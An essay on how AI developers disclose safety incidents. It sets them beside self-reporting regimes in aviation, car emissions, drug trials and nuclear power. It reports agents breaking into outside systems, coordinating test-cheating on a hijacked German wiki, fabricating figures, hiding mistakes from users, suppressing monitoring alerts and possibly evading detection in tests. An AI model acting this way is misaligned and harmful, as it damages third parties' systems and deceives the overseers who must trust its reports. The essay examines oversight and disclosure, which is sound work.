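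Insiders can investigate evaluation awareness more directly because they can alter the model. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to represent being in a test, then repeated its behavioural tests. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model became modestly more likely to help with misuse, with limited effects on its other behaviour. The ordinary tests may have made the model look slightly safer than it is. Alternatively, the model may use the same signals to detect suspicious requests, in which case suppressing them weakened a real safeguard.

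METR found some reassurance in Sol's obvious misbehaviour in June, because OpenAI had detected it and reported it to METR. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might simply have become better at evading detection, and that no ordinary test before release could determine whether they had. Astra's 0% came less than three months later. Finding out whether Astra misbehaves less or is better at evading detection would require studying how OpenAI trained it and what Astra has done in the company's own systems when it had no reason to suspect a test.

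## Do developers' reports leave out what matters?

Even a well-designed test is no use to outsiders if the developer doesn't report the result, or doesn't report what the model did to other people's computers during the test. The developer may not know about an event, may take months to report it, or may report some events and leave out others. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the developer is silent, but the remedies differ. Better monitoring helps only in the first case, and a reporting deadline can't make a developer report events it doesn't know about. If the developer is choosing what to report, outsiders need another source of information about the rest.

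All three happened in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems outside the companies that were running them.

### How long the public waited

The delays in this table run from the event to its disclosure. Where only the month of the event is known, the count starts on the last day of that month, so the true delay may be longer.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Disclosure | Delay | Who brought it to light |
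|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded to the internet to create a citation | October 2025 | Probably 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | At least 320 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | At least 96 days | Outside researchers and the press |
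| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 84 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days to OpenAI's announcement | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

OpenAI did not disclose its part in the Hugging Face break-in sooner mainly because it did not know about it. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI announced its part the next day, so it had been unaware of its role for nearly all of the ten days before disclosure. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped. But OpenAI was partly responsible for not knowing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents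 in ways that its own researchers considered important.

OpenAI seems to have been slow both to detect the file upload and to disclose it. A model that had to cite a source put a file online itself and then tried to cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, and the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* suggest that OpenAI found it on 25 May. If so, OpenAI didn't know about the upload for almost seven months and then took another 114 days to publish it.

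OpenAI published that case on 16 September with five others that had also been delayed. In one, discovered the same day in May, a model looking up earnings figures had used an exposed access key without permission and then made the figures up. OpenAI published the cases it discovered on 9 July and 9 August after 69 and 38 days. The company said it had often held findings back until it could put several into one report, according to ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. That is a much less troubling reason for delay than concealment, but the delay is just as bad for anyone whose system was affected.

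A private warning matters more to those people than publication because it lets them change passwords and check for damage. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Nobody can judge whether the warnings came in time without knowing the date of each notice.

Other developers have been slow too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's three break-ins happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have led Anthropic to check its own records. NPR reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to The Indian Express, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported such incidents months after they happened.

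### The German wiki

OpenAI's silence about DseWiki is the clearest case of a company not disclosing what it knew. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised activity, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

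The edits showed what the agents had done, but the evidence of what OpenAI knew came from unnamed employees. They told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but that denial does not cover executives who aren't lawyers. According to La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, four people also told Reuters that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had advised against investigating.

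OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The second reason has some force, since OpenAI had already reported that its models sometimes cheat and evade restrictions. But it had not reported that agents had been doing so for two months on someone else's website.

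Stan criticizes OpenAI for publishing categories of risk but withholding specific instances. Outsiders can compare a named website and date with the site's own records, but they have almost no way to check a statement like "The model sometimes tries to evade oversight." Stan's complaint became less fair nine days later, when OpenAI published its six cases, though the company said they were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full severity of what it had seen.

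What OpenAI disclosed also seems to have depended on who was asking. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told the Commission, which could fine it, but not the members of Congress, who could only request information. If it arrived later, press coverage may have prompted it.

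Outsiders have found other incidents. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it. These discoveries reveal little about how much remains hidden, because searches of the open web find only activity that leaves public traces. When an agent misuses a company's internal systems, the traces are in logs that the company controls.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

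On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for deciding which cases of misalignment to publish. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the case affected anyone outside the company, before deciding whether to disclose it.

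Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. If the twelve-day target had applied from the date of discovery, OpenAI would have published the cases it found on 25 May by about 10 June, more than three months before it did.

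This should reduce the delays that came from saving up findings, because OpenAI now intends to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. It does less for the most serious incidents. The Business Times reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the track for complex investigations, which has no deadline. Some delay is reasonable, since publishing too early could expose a weakness that a victim has yet to repair, but a private warning to the victim doesn't need to wait.

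OpenAI also decides for itself which cases qualify, and nobody outside the company sees the ones it rejects. It could publish how many cases staff flagged, how many it disclosed and how many it rejected. These counts would show how selective the process is without revealing sensitive details, although readers would still depend on staff to flag cases. The six published reports don't provide this information, and OpenAI itself warns that they don't show how often its models misbehave.

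### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, bringing the question of how many incidents the company had left out before a court. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

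The press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53. The state could still cite it, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, but SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably doesn't include most of these events. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered them.

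The older law also has limits. The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for example one for each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order requiring the company to test its models safely. That order could affect OpenAI much more than the penalties.

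The complaint says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls these "reported cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that they are self-reported cases, not confirmed attacks. Some may have been minor. According to NPR, the state claims that the figure is higher than anything OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If so, OpenAI gave the Attorney General's office a more complete count than it gave the public.

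The state says that even this count may be too low, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Around the start of October, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to passages of the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint accuses the company of withholding the "full universe of incidents" it knows about.

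These are only the state's allegations. The state sued less than seven weeks after announcing the October subpoena, and companies often take longer than that to produce records in a large investigation. The state has not shown that unreported incidents exist, only that it cannot rule them out. But a regulator without legal powers could not have gone this far, and the dispute shows that demanding documents does not settle whether a report is complete when the company decides which documents the demand covers.

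OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the technical and independent reports that the company had published since July, along with its stronger safeguards and its disclosure framework. He said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. His response is a better defense against the charge of indifference than against the charge of incomplete answers, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the list that a prosecutor wants.

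According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI missed the signs, its assurances about constant oversight may have been sincere but wrong, whereas if staff saw and ignored them, the assurances look much more like deception. Resolving this would require internal messages and monitoring records, which no published report contains.

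### Missing and late safety documents

Incidents happen irregularly, so readers have no way to know when to expect a report of one. They do expect a system card with each important model, and they notice if it is missing.

Since the start of 2025, several developers have published reports on their models late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. In December, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a technical report that included no safety test results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any safety tests before release, but acknowledged that the company might have done them without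 publishing the results.

In each of the first three cases, people could use the model before they could read about its risks. GPT-4.1 shows why a developer's own label for a model is a weak reason for not publishing a system card. In Anthropic's tests that summer, GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with dangerous requests. A model can have safety problems that its users would want to know about even if it isn't the most capable on the market.

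DeepSeek's silence is harder to interpret. The company may have run no tests, or it may have run them and got either good or bad results. It was able to test, since it had added a section on safety to its R1 paper only a few months earlier, after *Nature*'s referees asked for one. The most likely explanation is that nobody with power over the release of V3.2 asked for such a section. According to Transformer, the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Outsiders could also test it themselves, since DeepSeek published the weights.

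In theory, outsiders should be able to infer more than this from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing, sellers with good results will publish them. Sellers with average results will then publish too, to avoid being taken for the worst, until only the worst stay silent. The argument requires that buyers know the seller has results, that publishing them costs little, and that buyers care about them. For AI models, outsiders often don't know whether a test took place, and many customers choose a model for its price and ability. If a law required companies to run the test and report the results, outsiders would know that a silent company had broken the law, though they still wouldn't know whether its model was dangerous.

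### What employees can add

Outsiders found the wiki, and employees revealed that OpenAI had already known about it. Without the employees' disclosure, OpenAI could have said that it had only just found out, and nobody could have contradicted it.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments. The signatories did not think that all the companies would share this information voluntarily. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports that they described two obstacles to speaking out. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws also offered too little protection, because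 they cover people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act.

They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted to be free to go to the public until such a process existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, and that it had to protect its technology from hostile countries. Both channels were inside the company, so they did not meet the request.

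SB 53's whistleblower protections have since met part of it, and the law also forbids contracts that would stop protected staff from reporting. But the law probably wouldn't protect an employee who told a journalist about a hijacked wiki, because the wiki posed no catastrophic danger and the law doesn't cover reports to the press.

European rules are broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it protects those who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. That may help staff in Europe, but probably not those in San Francisco, where the relevant records and most of the people who understand them are likely to be.

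Legal protection also does little if staff don't trust it. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its employees from speaking up about safety, and the October dismissals may have had the same effect. The Attorney General's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. An employee who does can identify a missing report, but their account is also incomplete. They may have seen one alarming message and not the investigation that explained it, so an investigator still has to check their account against the company's records.

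### The cost of candour

Developers sometimes disclose unflattering information about themselves. In September, OpenAI reported that one of its models had been writing instructions into its own summaries to hide mistakes from users, which nobody outside the company could have discovered. The wiki story had put OpenAI under heavy pressure to be more open, but it could have chosen more flattering examples. In the same publication, OpenAI stated that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic also announced its three break-ins itself.

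Such admissions make a developer's other statements somewhat more credible, but readers still can't tell how much it kept back.

California's suit may also make companies less willing to publish. According to the Associated Press, Bonta quotes OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that any honest report could later be used as evidence against the company. But the suit also criticizes OpenAI for saying too little, and Reuters notes that several developers disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had found them. A company that stays silent can also be sued, including for concealing what happened.

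Whether disclosing or hiding an incident is the greater risk depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company *D* in lawsuits and lost business, hiding it would cost *H* if it came out, and the chance of its coming out is *q*. A company that cares only about money will disclose when *D* is less than *qH*. This means *H* must be more than twice *D* if outsiders would discover half of all incidents, and more than twenty times *D* if they would discover one in twenty.

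Incidents on public websites are relatively easy to discover, so a company has a financial reason to report them. For an unwelcome test result or an agent that misused internal systems, *q* depends almost entirely on staff and on evaluators with inside access. A law can raise *q* by protecting those people, raise *H* by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, and lower *D* by limiting the use of a prompt, honest report in court. However, people harmed by an AI system may need that report to prove their case. A narrower rule could protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for the underlying conduct if someone proves it from other evidence.

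## How self-reporting fared in aviation, cars and medicines

Half a century ago, American aviation began protecting people who report their own mistakes, after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

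### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the FAA, because it could also fine them and suspend their licences. In April 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no such powers. According to an FAA circular quoted by the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, this would keep people who filed reports anonymous and so "increase the flow of information".

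A pilot who has broken a rule gets limited protection in return for a report. The FAA may still find that a violation took place, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
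- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it

NASA returns a date-stamped strip from the form as proof of submission, then removes anything that could identify the pilot and destroys the original report.

The scheme works partly because air traffic controllers and radar may record a violation even if the pilot doesn't report it, so reporting is an easy way for pilots to protect themselves. A pilot who is sure that nobody noticed has less to gain from reporting, but also little to fear from it.

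NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Staff with experience as pilots, controllers and mechanics read every report. NASA can't order repairs itself, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a warning on the pavement.

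The number of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how dangerous flying is. An accident or incident rate needs a count of events and a count of flights, and the system supplies neither. People choose whether to report, and several may report the same event. If reports of some mistake rise from 100 to 150 a year, pilots may be making it 50% more often, or the share who report it may have risen from 20% to 30%. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but the drop doesn't show whether each flight became safer. NASA therefore describes the reports as complementary to data from other monitoring. They are useful for explaining why something went wrong, which a radar track rarely can.

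### What the FAA didn't learn about the 737 MAX

The same regulator did much worse when it relied on reports from a manufacturer that wanted its approval. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

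The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, with much of the work delegated to Boeing. Under this arrangement, some Boeing employees are supposed to represent the FAA when they check whether the company's designs meet the agency's rules, but Boeing pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces what these employees knew and what they passed on.

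| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew of the test told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed | The committee found no evidence that the delegate mentioned the plan |
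| 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The delegate did not pass them on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the sensors did not work | A delegate who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

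Some of these omissions broke no rule. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, although federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The other official inquiries put more of the blame on the FAA. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS could now operate more widely, but the official who approved the changes reported never being told, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents did not keep up with changes to MCAS and contained no assessment of it as a complete system. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing,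 FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's description of MCAS lacked full details of when it activated and how far it could push the nose down.

The international reviewers did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs. But the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA.

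In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the first crash. Audits that check only whether an AI developer followed its own framework could fail in the same way.

No system on the ground measured how MCAS behaved in service, so the errors were discovered through flight recorders, whistleblowers and about 600,000 pages of records the committee obtained from Boeing, the FAA and others. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS.

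### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen reported accurate emissions measurements to its regulators, but the cars emitted less than usual during the tests. American carmakers and importers run most emissions tests themselves and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of the tests. Each test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while it follows a fixed pattern of speeds.

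From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised the official emissions test from readings such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog. A second laboratory that repeated the test would therefore have confirmed Volkswagen's figures.

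In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the American cars to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, where diesels were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. Gregory Thompson and colleagues at the university fitted portable instruments to the exhausts and drove the cars through cities, on motorways and up hills.

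The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. Both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route. Its results suggested that the instruments worked and that a diesel could meet the standard in ordinary driving.

The university published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults. It recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian officials found that their emissions were still far too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat emissions tests. The company's American settlements in 2016 and early 2017 came to roughly $19 billion.

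Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for about six years despite having a great deal to lose, presumably because it did not expect to be caught. Two later changes targeted that expectation more directly than higher fines would have. The Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests they could not predict, and in 2017 the European Union began requiring road measurements for new models.

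### Medicines and the missing trials

To sell a drug in the US, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plans and results, including the disappointing ones. It can also publish the trials in medical journals, where most doctors read about them. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, realised that the reports sent to the FDA could be used to check the published ones.

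In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues examined the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the conclusion of any article they found with the FDA's.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
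|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's files showed positive results in 38 of 74 (51%). The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so selective publication inflated it by about a third.

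The drugs beat placebos overall, and the numbers in many of the articles may have been accurate. Readers were misled mainly by omissions and by articles that highlighted a favourable result when the one named in the original plan had failed. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld trials and how often journals had rejected them. Either way, the regulator, which could refuse to license the drugs, had a far more complete account than the public. California alleges a similar difference between what OpenAI told the state's Attorney General and what it published about AI incidents.

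#### Putting a trial on record before it starts

Turner's comparison depended on files that most doctors never saw. Public registration lets anyone make the same comparison. Before the first patient joins, the sponsor enters the trial in a public database, listing its design, planned number of patients, main outcome and expected finishing date. The entry remains, so readers can see whether the results are missing or the published article reports a different main outcome.

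Sponsors have to register trials before seeing the results, because otherwise they would register only the trials that went well. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would not publish unregistered trials, and a 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to register them and later post their results.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome. After 2000, when such trials had to be registered, only 2 of 25 did. Ordinary care and other things also changed over those decades, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But once trials were registered, researchers could no longer search through many outcomes and present whichever looked best as the main one.

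The duty to report results has worked less well. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 of them (41%) within the legal deadline of one year, and for 2,686 (64%) by the end of the study. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies complied more often than sponsors such as universities, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few. Much of the failure to report was therefore probably due to neglect, or a lack of staff to do the paperwork, rather than an attempt to hide bad results.

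The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Even so, because the trials were registered, DeVito and his co-authors could identify each of the 1,523 with missing results, which nobody could do for AI developers' safety tests.

Reporting was somewhat better for newer antidepressants. In 2022 Turner and other colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four more recent drugs. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 had been published. Of the other 15, seven were reported accurately, two were presented as positive, and six were unpublished. Seven of 15 is a large improvement on 3 of 36 in the earlier comparison, but more than half of the unfavourable trials were still missing or misreported.

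Someone also has to check published trials against the register. In a project published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols. They found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 trials, and the journals printed only 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this kind of misreporting.

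### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies that check their own work, given how self-checking has turned out elsewhere. Four conditions explain much of the difference between the successes and failures of self-reporting in older industries, and frontier AI meets each only partly or not at all.

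Some AI employees have legal protection if they report a danger, under California's SB 53 or the EU's whistleblower directive. But neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice sends reports to a neutral body like NASA that can promise not to punish the reporter. Such a body would be harder to run for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident would often identify the company. Pilots also mainly need protection from the regulator, while an AI researcher who reveals a problem may be more afraid of dismissal, which a promise of no fines wouldn't prevent. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice.

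Outsiders can independently test released AI models, but with weaker safeguards than they have when testing cars. West Virginia University's engineers could drive where they liked, with their own instruments, and Volkswagen had no way of knowing. Most AI models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can see every request and could, in principle, recognise a known tester's account. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, and publishing the model's weights removes it, but in either case the model itself may still detect that it is being tested.

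Volkswagen could have escaped detection much more easily if it had chosen the route for the road tests of its cars. When a company uses an AI model only internally, evaluators have no equivalent of a public road and can test the model only on terms the company accepts. This supports the recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that auditors should be free to set their own measures and criteria, rather than just check the tests a company has selected.

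Frontier AI has no general register of safety tests. Some researchers register individual studies, as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory trial of novices, and developers who follow the STREAM standard state whether they chose their threshold before running a test. A regulator or government institute could go further and require developers to file a list of the tests their release decision will depend on, with the thresholds and planned elicitation, before training ends. The filing could stay confidential until release if it contained dangerous details. Readers of the system card could then check whether any listed test was missing.

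Registration would catch fewer omissions in AI than it does in medicine. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it needs ethical approval, hospitals and often hundreds of patients. An AI company can run a test in an afternoon, see the score and then decide whether to list the test. Developers also test unfinished models constantly during training, and registering every attempt would produce more entries than anyone could read. Registration works best for expensive, planned studies, such as trials with human volunteers. For routine tests, an automatic log that the company cannot edit would probably be more useful.

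The law provides for penalties in the EU and California. But Boeing and Volkswagen withheld information even though they risked losing far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, and many clinical trial sponsors ignored the threat of a daily fine that nobody collected.

The power to refuse approval may matter more than any fine, because it gives the regulator a reason to ask for evidence and the company a reason to supply it. The FDA held the unfavourable antidepressant trials because companies had to submit their trial results before they could sell the drugs. Approval does not guarantee safety when the regulator depends on the applicant to explain what is new, as the 737 MAX showed. By contrast, frontier AI developers in the US and the EU don't need a licence to release a model.

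## Did peer review stay candid in nuclear power, accounting and chemicals?

A reviewer who has full access and finds a serious fault may still keep quiet for fear of being reviewed next or losing a client. Other industries have relied on rivals and paid reviewers for decades, and the results have varied widely.

### Why nuclear operators began inspecting each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made much the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

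President Carter's commission on the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to do this. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, and its report is one of the fullest public accounts of how INPO's reviews worked.

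The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' motive. A second accident, at the country's worst-run plant, could have turned the public against all the others. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees thought shared danger and professional pride made the reviews work, but he also credited the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he likened to a gorilla in the closet.

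### How a plant review works

Around 2010, a review team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one review. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up their findings and going through them with INPO's president.

On site, the team observed maintenance, ran control-room crews through emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, watched the reactor start up or shut down. It compared what it saw with INPO's written standards, which are often stricter than the law.

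The team then met the utility's chief executive and presented the plant's strengths, its weaknesses and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance that substantially reduces the margin of safety. Team members could also pass on impressions they couldn't fully document. The utility had to reply with specific commitments, and the next team, about two years later, checked whether it had kept them.

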